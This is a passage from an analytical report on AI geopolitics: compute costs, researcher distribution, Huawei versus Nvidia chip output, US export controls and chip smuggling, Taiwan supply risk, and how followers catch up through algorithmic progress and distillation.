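or about 70 million chip-hours. Renting the chips at $2 to $3 an hour would cost between $140 million and $210 million. Any of the five countries in the table could pay that. Anthropic spends as much on compute and infrastructure in less than two days.

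Runs of this size can be enough because developers have found other ways to improve a model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites Kaplan's data on three successive versions of Claude Sonnet. After pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, the three did almost equally well at predicting text, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan uses them to illustrate how much reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, can add.

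Kaplan's figure has limits as evidence about the frontier. It covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. But Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply there that it describes only "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest ones may have used more. A run ten times larger would cost $1.4–2.1 billion at the same prices. Anthropic may also be unusual, because its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

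More importantly, the final training run is a small part of the cost. Before it, researchers train many smaller models to find out which data, methods and settings work. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says that the large companies are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explains in the same article that a company wants to be sure its methods are right before it commits to a long and expensive run. Improving methods therefore requires compute too, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) makes this point about the whole field.

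Anthropic's accounts show that about 60 per cent of its compute spending in 2025 went to research and training, and the rest to serving customers. The same split in the third quarter of 2026 would leave roughly $6 billion for research and training, enough for thirty or forty runs of 10^26 operations each. The share may have fallen as Anthropic gained customers, and the money also pays for unreleased models. Even so, most of the money must go on something other than the final runs of the models Kaplan describes.

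Limits on experiments can hold back even the richest companies. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that a larger version would have run into limits on time and on compute for experiments. Spending heavily on the final training run does not replace those experiments. Elon Musk's xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, Transformer reports, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, and some suspect that xAI's methods were behind those of its competitors.

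Kaplan's statement implies a lower barrier for a country that already knows how to train such a model, but working out the method independently still costs billions.

### Where the researchers are

A fairly small number of people hold much of this knowledge. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic earned about $14 million per employee in the spring of 2026, which implies a staff of only two or three thousand. A middle power does not need a large workforce to build a frontier model, but it needs some of the few people who have done it before, and the leading companies can pay them very well.

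Chinese organisations now employ about 37 per cent of the world's top AI researchers and American ones about 32 per cent, according to CFR. If the trend of the past ten years continues, China could have twice as many top researchers as the United States in 2028, but the present gap of five points is a safer guide.

Counts of published papers show a similar shift. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, finds that China's share rose from under 5 per cent to nearly 36 per cent over those years, while the combined share of the United States and the European Union fell from over 57 per cent to less than 25 per cent. China also has the largest share of highly cited papers. Stanford gives China a lower share of all AI papers, 23.2 per cent. Hung's figure covers only the half or so of papers for which the database lists the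 authors' institutions, which may explain some of the difference.

Publication counts are a poor measure of who can build a frontier model. Hung cites research showing that highly cited researchers and specialists in deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, are among the most likely to leave universities for companies. Companies publish less of their work than universities do, so a researcher who moves from Stanford to OpenAI may disappear from the American publication count just as she starts work on a frontier model.

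The United States has long added to its own graduates by attracting researchers from abroad. The number of AI scholars moving there has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, with much of the fall in the latest year, according to The Next Web's report on Stanford's index. Most of the researchers who came earlier are still there, so the effect on American laboratories will probably take years to show fully. The fall also doesn't prove that researchers who might once have moved to the United States are going to China or staying there instead. Switzerland now has the most AI researchers and developers per head.

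### Europe's ties to the two leaders

Europe has plenty of researchers but does little to combine them. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, which found research splitting into two spheres, draws on nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. Simple counts of joint papers favour large countries, so the paper compares each count with the number expected if countries chose partners at random, given how much each one collaborates. In 2021, for example, Tunisia and France wrote 52 papers together, while Italy and France wrote 198. But the 52 made up almost 15 per cent of Tunisia's collaborations, and the 198 only about 5 per cent of Italy's.

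By this measure, the United States had unusually strong ties with 46 countries between 2017 and 2021, and China had them with 17, mostly neighbours and old partners such as Pakistan. Britain, Germany, France and Italy had unusually strong ties with smaller European countries but not with one another. The European Union has more international collaborations than either the United States or China, yet its research looks like several separate national networks.

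Between 2000 and 2021, Britain and Germany grew closer to the United States in research collaboration, but not to China. France, Italy and the Netherlands grew closer to both countries. South Korea, India, Singapore, Taiwan and Poland moved toward China and away from the United States. These trends do not show how closely each country works with either power. India, for example, still collaborated with American researchers more than chance would predict. The data end before ChatGPT and the main American controls on AI chips, so these ties may be quite different now.

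If Europe tries to reach the AI frontier, the weak ties among its largest research countries may matter more than their ties to the United States or China, because a joint laboratory would have to bring together people who have seldom worked with one another. Collaboration with the United States helps European researchers learn new methods, but it also gives them American contacts who can offer them jobs.

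### How the loop could break

American spending depends on investors' patience, and there were signs of strain in late 2026. According to Fitzgerald, the four largest spenders had $62 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and capital investment) over the previous twelve months, 70 per cent less than a year before. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 per cent in one day in October after it missed analysts' forecasts. Investors were worried about its search business as well as its AI spending. Radar Digital has since reported stagnant revenue at OpenAI and a forecast that the company will burn through $45 billion in cash.

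However, Microsoft says demand for its services still exceeds supply, and Epoch AI's study of Anthropic concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. A slump would slow the growth of the American lead more than reverse it. Chips already in data centres would keep working, and companies that only kept their spending constant would still add compute for years.

OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world as a whole by taking a larger share of it, and Epoch AI calculates that they could run out of room to do so within a few years. After that, fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year from a base of about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. If it doesn't, the price of entry will rise more slowly, which would help China and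 any middle power that had kept paying until then.

A shortage of electricity could hold back the United States sooner than a shortage of money. Its grid suffers from decades of underinvestment, and protests over living costs, jobs and the environment have led some states to resist new data centres. China generates twice as much electricity, and its reserve margin, the spare capacity above peak demand, has never fallen below 80 per cent. American companies can get around a shortage by building data centres abroad. This gives countries with spare power something to offer them, but hosting data centres doesn't give those countries a frontier model of their own.

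Tighter immigration rules would hurt the United States gradually, unless Washington also drove out researchers who had already settled, as Germany did after 1933. The country can probably manage with fewer arrivals for several years because its companies already employ so many experienced people. But new researchers trained in China or Europe would find it easier to stay there, and American companies would have to open laboratories abroad to hire them.

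China's weak point is revenue. MiniMax and Z.ai were spending many times what they earned in 2025, and shareholders may not tolerate that for long if prices stay low. Small developers could fail or merge without much effect on China's position, since Alibaba and ByteDance have other income and Beijing has reasons beyond profit to support a national industry. The greater risk is that research costs keep rising several-fold a year, because Chinese companies would then have to match spending that their American rivals fund from customer revenue. State funds could cover part of the difference, but they can't buy the most advanced chips while Washington blocks their sale.

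## Chips and the limits on China's supply

According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), American export controls on AI cover advanced chips, the machines for making them, and the services of leading foreign factories such as those of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). China can still make its own AI chips, but in much smaller numbers than Nvidia, and their performance is about four years behind Nvidia's.

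### From design to package

An AI chip is several pieces of silicon in one package. The logic dies do the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them hold the data and pass it to the logic dies through thousands of tiny wires. Nvidia and Huawei design their chips and hire other companies to make most of the parts.

China's lack of the most advanced lithography machines limits its logic dies. The Dutch company ASML makes almost all of these machines, which print finer features, so more transistors fit into the same area and each chip can do more. Without them, SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has to print the finest layers in several passes on older machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, Epoch AI reports, while TSMC fits 224 million with the process it uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

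Older machines also lower the yield, the share of dies that work. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put SMIC's yield below 50 per cent and TSMC's at 90. Large dies make the problem worse. If defects fall at random with density D, a die of area A works with probability

Y = e^(−DA).

In an example from Epoch AI, a phone chip of 137 square millimetres has a yield of 70 per cent. At the same defect density, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies, about the size of Nvidia's, would work. Huawei has responded by making its dies smaller. The Ascend 910C, its best AI chip of 2025, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, this change would raise the yield from 18 to 35 per cent.

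Nvidia buys high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the memory makers SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which produce it by stacking memory dies. The US restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce it in volume.

The last step, packaging, joins the logic and the memory on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon full of wiring. China is strong in packaging because foreign companies have outsourced it to Chinese firms for decades, and the controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding dies. But TSMC has quickly expanded its capacity for this kind of packaging, from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, by the estimates that Epoch AI uses.

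Chinese companies have found large gaps in the controls. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC in violation of the rules. Washington announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 but gave companies until the end of the month to comply, and Samsung shipped about seven million stacks to China in the meantime. Japan and the Netherlands often match American limits on chipmaking machines six months late or not at all, which gives Chinese factories time to stock up.

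### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Huawei has the largest share of the market for Chinese-designed AI chips, so Epoch AI uses it to measure China's progress. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. On average, a Huawei chip has about 0.6 times the rated performance of an H100 and an Nvidia chip about 3.9 times. Huawei's output would therefore provide as much compute as 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei, the figure is 6 per cent.

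Few of those 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, cheaper memory instead of HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would be around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. That figure is closer to a lower bound than a forecast, because it leaves out chips with slower memory, which make up half of this year's total.

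Epoch AI splits the gap into differences in how much usable HBM each company has and how much compute it gets from each gigabyte.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | about 200 times | about 100 times |

Memory accounts for most of the gap in 2026. SMIC can make more logic dies than Huawei has HBM for, so more memory would mean more chips. Memory should become less scarce as CXMT expands its HBM production from about 30,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, according to the model's forecasts. By then Nvidia's chips will be so much better that Huawei will get far less compute than Nvidia from the same amount of memory.

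Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips in each of the next two generations, ending with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20 per cent, so most of the gain must come from larger dies or more dies per package, both of which lead to more failures. Nvidia is also enlarging its packages, and it has a better process. On paper, its best chip is about seven times as powerful as Huawei's now and will be about 17.5 times as powerful next year. The Ascend 970 should come close to Nvidia's B200, a chip from late 2024.

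For the longer term, Huawei is counting on LogicFolding, a technique that stacks logic dies to fit in more transistors without finer printing. Huawei says it raised the density of its 2026 phone chip by 54 per cent. AI chips are much harder to stack, partly because they draw hundreds of watts instead of about ten. Yield is also a problem. Unless Huawei tests the dies before bonding them, a 12 per cent yield on large dies would mean that only about 1 per cent of stacked pairs had two working dies. The first Ascend AI chip to use LogicFolding is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship stacked logic made on a much finer process.

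Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations came to nearly the same conclusion in his December 2025 paper *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which forecast a seventeenfold gap between the best chips by 2027 and put Huawei's total output that year at 1 to 2 per cent of Nvidia's. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because his forecast and the earlier one both rely on Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans.

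### What could overturn the forecast

Analysts have underestimated Huawei before. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that it could not make even a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei then built the 950PR around slower memory. It designed the chip for processing users' prompts, because this stage of running a model needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth (the speed at which data moves in and out of memory).

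More memory alone would not close the gap. In one Epoch AI scenario, Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories, at a cost of over $40 billion. Huawei's output would still be 11 per cent of Nvidia's. In another scenario, China expands memory production faster than analysts expect and devotes 30 per cent of it to HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia should make in 2028.

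A change in chip performance would matter more. Epoch AI assumes that China won't have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, and that the United States and its allies won't sell it any. If either assumption is wrong, SMIC could make much denser chips, and the forecast for the end of the decade would be wrong too. Nvidia's progress could also slow. Its Rubin Ultra systems have reportedly been delayed to 2028, and a shortage of HBM may force Nvidia to give the chip less memory.

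H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, but some AI work depends more on memory bandwidth. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output in 2028 would be about 3 per cent of Nvidia's when measured by bandwidth, instead of 1 per cent when measured by arithmetic. Epoch AI thinks the Ascend 950DT may offer as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, though it has to guess the Huawei chip's price.

Huawei tries to compensate for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its newest system will link up to 8,192, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. But distant chips have to share connections, so the software must keep most of the traffic between nearby chips. Huawei's software is far behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but had to go back to Nvidia. Chinese developers could help Huawei improve the software if they used its chips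 more, but most still choose Nvidia when they can.

### Nvidia chips sold under licence

From October 2022, the US government barred sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, and Nvidia designed weaker ones for the Chinese market. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which has over six times the processing power of the best chip it had previously permitted. McGuire warned that three million H200s would give China more compute in 2026 than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

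Since January 2026, officials have considered each application separately. They require evidence that the sale won't reduce the supply to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. The government also charges a 25 per cent tariff as the chips pass through the United States.

A US official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Beijing approved the first imports in August, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

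Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it had stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The licensing policy seems to have survived, since Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, treats withdrawing the licences as something Washington might still do. Nvidia therefore appears to be allowed to sell H200s to China with a licence, but it isn't doing so.

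AsiaOne also cites a report that some 600,000 H200s are sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing has withheld approval for large imports. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion, which would come to $4,000 per chip, less than a tenth of the H100's original price. Nvidia may not have booked most of the revenue yet, or the 600,000 figure may be too high. If the figure is right, Beijing is keeping out compute equal to about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year.

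### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 is the median of a blend of two estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legal supply chains, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Almost 90 per cent of these came from two cases, involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the Singapore company Megaspeed. Epoch AI discounted the total for allegations that might be wrong and shipments that might not have arrived, then scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied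 the likely number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells and got 700,000.

The two methods share some cases, so their agreement provides only modest support. The assumed detection rate is the biggest source of doubt, since Epoch AI considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. Trade records offer some separate evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

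American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad until November 2026, so they could use restricted chips without smuggling them. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. An export lawyer it cites thinks the training may have taken place in data centres outside China.

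The US Commerce Department moved to close this route on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide significant compute to Chinese companies. Linked data centres count as one, and the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips needed to train a frontier model.

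Data centres that already exceed the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government considers diversion likely.

Rhodium Group estimates that in 2027 installed compute in the United States will be six times the compute available to Chinese firms, and that the ratio would double to twelve if Washington stopped remote access, smuggling and H200 sales. About half the compute that Chinese firms would otherwise have that year would therefore come from foreign chips that Washington could still cut off.

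### Whether the controls work

Supporters of the export controls consider them the main reason China is behind. McGuire argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms and electricity, so chips are the only real American advantage. Patel and colleagues calculated that with unlimited high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei could have made over five million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 instead of 300,000. DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint.

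Critics argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. Campanella and Haigh (2025) write that China "now has every reason" to do so. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, wanted to keep China dependent on American chips. Huawei's purchases of chipmaking machines fit the critics' account, growing from almost nothing in 2022, when the main controls began, to $7.3 billion in 2024. Shortages have also made Chinese developers use chips more efficiently, for example by processing users' requests in larger batches and dividing the work of running a model among different chips.

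The critics also point to lost revenue. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, models a full decoupling in which American chipmakers lose all their sales in China, many of them to rivals in other countries. For AI chips, this loss is small for now because demand exceeds supply. The Center for a New American Security argues in a paper on chip shortages (CNAS 2026) that every chip that goes to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies.

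Beijing's behaviour in 2026 poses a problem for both camps' arguments. McGuire had called its refusal of weaker Nvidia chips "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better ones, but when Washington offered better ones, Beijing still kept most of them out. Huang's plan also can't work if Beijing refuses the chips meant to keep China dependent. China's drive for self-sufficiency is also older than the main controls, since its 2017 AI plan already identified hardware as a weakness.

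Rhodium Group's scenarios can test the critics' argument on its own terms. The table shows installed compute in the United States as a multiple of the compute available to Chinese firms.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent chips from American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

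Suppose strict controls would make Chinese chipmaking grow quickly, while letting Chinese firms rent chips would keep its growth slow. The gap in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, but strict controls would have given the United States a wider lead in 2027. The argument that controls backfire therefore depends mainly on what happens after 2030, when a self-sufficient China could keep growing and Washington would have nothing left to withhold.

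The new rule on rented chips should provide better evidence. Chinese developers still had stockpiles, smuggled chips and foreign data centres between 2023 and 2025, so their average lag of seven months in that period, as the controls tightened, doesn't show that the controls don't matter. If those sources shrink in 2027 and the lag grows over the next generation or two of models, lack of compute is probably the main cause. If the lag stays the same despite a real fall in supply, supporters of the controls have overestimated the importance of chips.

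Chinese companies also earn much less than American ones, which complicates this test. McGuire says they invest little because they can't get chips, but they may not have the money to invest more. Comparing companies within China would help. If those with access to H200s or foreign data centres caught up faster than equally rich rivals without that access, chips would be the more likely explanation.

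Testing the claim that export controls push China toward self-sufficiency requires comparing tools that the United States controls with tools that it doesn't. If the claim is right, Chinese firms should be replacing foreign tools fastest where foreign suppliers can't sell. The early evidence is mixed. China still buys many uncontrolled bonding machines from the Dutch company Besi, and its share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 to 45 per cent during 2025. But the Chinese company Naura introduced its own bonding machine in March 2026, which suggests that Chinese firms want domestic suppliers even when they can buy abroad, perhaps because they expect future controls.

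### A Taiwan crisis and a full break in trade

A war or blockade around Taiwan would cut off chips for both countries. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. It made the estimate by tracing chips through input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. It modelled both a Taiwan shock and a break in trade between the rival powers.

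Such tables can reveal dependence that trade figures miss. If an American carmaker buys a control unit from Mexico that contains a Taiwanese chip, for instance, the trade figures show an import from Mexico. Economists put the inputs that each industry needs per dollar of output into a matrix A. The total inputs behind a dollar of final goods, including suppliers' suppliers, are then

(I − A)^−1 = I + A + A² + A³ + …,

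where I stands for the final goods themselves and each later term adds another round of suppliers. The carmaker's control unit is in A and the chip inside it is in A². Using data of this kind, Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos (2023), in *Hidden Exposure*, found that American reliance on China was much larger than conventional trade figures suggested.

China's exposure is probably higher because its huge electronics industry puts foreign chips into phones, computers and cars for the rest of the world. The standard method assumes that industries use inputs in fixed proportions, so it leaves out stockpiles and substitutes. It can also understate the damage, because a missing one-dollar chip can stop a factory from finishing a car.

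The ratio covers chips in general, but the United States is more exposed for AI chips. In 2022, Taiwan had 92 per cent of the world's capacity for the most complex logic chips and the United States had none, according to ITIF (2025). The economics firm Chmura reports that 94 per cent of American imports of graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia makes, came from Taiwan as of January 2026. A Taiwan crisis could stop most of Nvidia's production, while SMIC and CXMT could keep making Ascend chips in mainland China.

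Even so, China would need many years to catch up. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and China about 2 million. The US share of all AI compute since 2022 is 72 per cent, and the same share of the world total would be about 16 million. Huawei could add about a million a year by 2028 with Chinese HBM, and at that rate China would need fourteen years to close the gap. In practice it would take less time, because American chips would wear out and not be replaced.

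Losing TSMC's production would hurt Chinese AI in other ways. The phone makers Oppo and Xiaomi get their processors from TSMC, and without it they would want manufacturing capacity at SMIC that now goes to AI chips. Patel and colleagues also believe that Huawei uses shell companies to get TSMC to make the networking chips for its large systems. TSMC also makes the H200s in Hong Kong and the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

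ITIF cites an estimate that a major disruption in Taiwan would raise the price of logic chips in the wider American economy by 59 per cent. The United States should become less vulnerable as it builds more chip factories. According to an industry forecast in the Taipei Times (2025), it will have almost 30 per cent of world capacity for chips below 10 nanometres by 2032, and China will have 2 per cent. A crisis in 2027 would therefore harm American AI much more than one in 2032.

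If the United States and China decoupled without a war, Nvidia would keep its Taiwanese factories and China would lose the foreign chips and tools it still buys. The United States would also lose some supplies. According to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, American chipmakers buy more than 5 per cent of their equipment and materials from China, which also has about 90 per cent of the rare earths needed to make chips. Beijing used this leverage in 2025, when it cut off rare earths. Patel and colleagues report that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to restart the shipments.

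## How countries behind the frontier catch up

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with about a seventh of America's compute. Followers can stay this close because they learn the leaders' methods or copy their results, and because the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling.

### Channels of diffusion

The most valuable ideas have probably spread through published research. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in a public paper in 2017. In 2022 DeepMind published the "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Anyone could use both for free. Leading companies have since become much more secretive. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that OpenAI explained GPT-2's architecture,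 data and algorithms in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023.

Other laboratories still publish useful work. OLMo 3.1 Think, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has almost 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that it does about as well as Grok 4 on several benchmarks because the institute carefully selected and cleaned its training data.

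When companies don't publish their methods, the methods still spread as employees change jobs. Pilz and colleagues thought that by 2023 this was the main way new methods spread. An engineer who leaves knows which of a hundred experiments worked, so her new employer doesn't have to run the other ninety-nine. This knowledge is especially valuable to a developer that is short of chips. It spreads more easily between two companies in San Francisco than from San Francisco to Paris or Beijing.

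An open-weight release gives other countries a finished model. A company in India can download it, study its architecture and adapt it to local languages the same week. The download doesn't include the training data or the experience of building the model, so the company will have to download the next generation too. Since almost all the leading open models are Chinese, open releases help third countries more than they help China. American companies usually keep their best models closed. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scores 141 on Epoch AI's index, and two days later it released GPT-5, which scores 150, as a closed model.

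Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. The leader had to work out how to make a model solve hard problems, but a follower can collect that model's solutions and use them as training examples. This costs much less, and ordinary access to the stronger model may be enough. But the examples are only as good as the model that produced them, so distillation is better for catching up than for overtaking.

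Followers can also rediscover a method, and knowing that it works saves them from spending years on dead ends. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but it did not publish the training method. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the method DeepSeek rediscovered, because published research and the outputs of OpenAI's model could both have helped.

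Spies could also steal a model's weights. The follower would immediately gain the leader's current capability but, as with a downloaded model, would not learn how to build the next one.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates a faster rate for language models, with the compute needed falling about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023.

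A newer estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, whose method also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k ln F + b,

where k measures how much compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

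e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 50. The Llama 2 family gives a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20.

A follower cares most about how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after someone else has reached it. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a LessWrong post, tracks the least compute used to reach each score on the Artificial Analysis index. Between 2023 and 2025, that amount fell 16-fold a year by the median and about 60-fold by a weighted average. The post's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 200.

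A critic in the comments calls this an overestimate because developers tune newer models more closely to the benchmarks, and because reasoning models move some of the cost from training to use, where the calculation doesn't count it. But the critic agrees that threefold is too low for catching up.

Epoch AI's data include a case in which a follower nearly matched a leading model within six months, using far less training compute. GPT-5 took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of it with 5.8 × 10^24 training operations, about one-eleventh as many. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, that reduction should have taken 16 months. Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, and one pair of models may not be representative, but the result is what one would expect if followers gain from distillation and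 rediscovery as well as from shared methods.

### Why diffusion does not remove the leader's advantage

Pilz and colleagues provide the standard account of what falling requirements do to the distribution of capability. They write a model's performance p as

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where i is the money spent on training compute, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a.

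These improvements have an access effect, meaning that more developers can afford any given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The improvements also have a performance effect, because the same budget buys a better model, and the largest spender benefits from this too. By the time a small company can afford last year's best capability, the largest spender has usually developed a new one.

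On this account, capabilities can spread widely while the same developers stay ahead. The leaders' advantage grows if they increase their spending faster than everyone else or keep their new methods to themselves. It shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing by spending more on that task. But where rivals compete directly, as in financial trading, a developer with a tiny lead can win most of the reward.

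### The argument for convergence

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns work like a ceiling on the whole field. They start from the standard relation between training compute C and loss L, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

L = A·C^(−α) + L₀.

L₀ is the error that no amount of compute can remove. With the paper's value of α, 0.155, ten times the compute removes only about 30 per cent of the error above L₀.

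"Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth" compares a leader with a "meek" developer that never spends more than $1,000 on a training run. Both start with the same budget, and both benefit as chips improve 1.4-fold and methods 2.8-fold a year. The leader also increases its spending about 3.6-fold a year. On these assumptions, the difference in their models' loss (a measure of prediction error) grows at first, peaks after a little over three years, and then shrinks toward zero.

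The paper's evidence is mixed. Cheap models quickly approached the best ones on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, but the gap between models of a fixed size and the best models seemed constant or growing. The paper also leaves open whether the argument holds for reinforcement learning, which can teach a model skills that go beyond imitating human text. This is a serious doubt, since some recent gains at the frontier came from reinforcement learning.

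Even if the argument is right, it doesn't imply a shorter lag. In this model, effective compute (the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) grows about 14-fold a year for the leader and about 4-fold for the meek developer. The meek developer therefore falls nearly six months further behind every year, even as the difference in loss becomes too small to notice. So there can be both a persistent leader, as Pilz and colleagues argue, and convergence, as Gundlach and colleagues argue.

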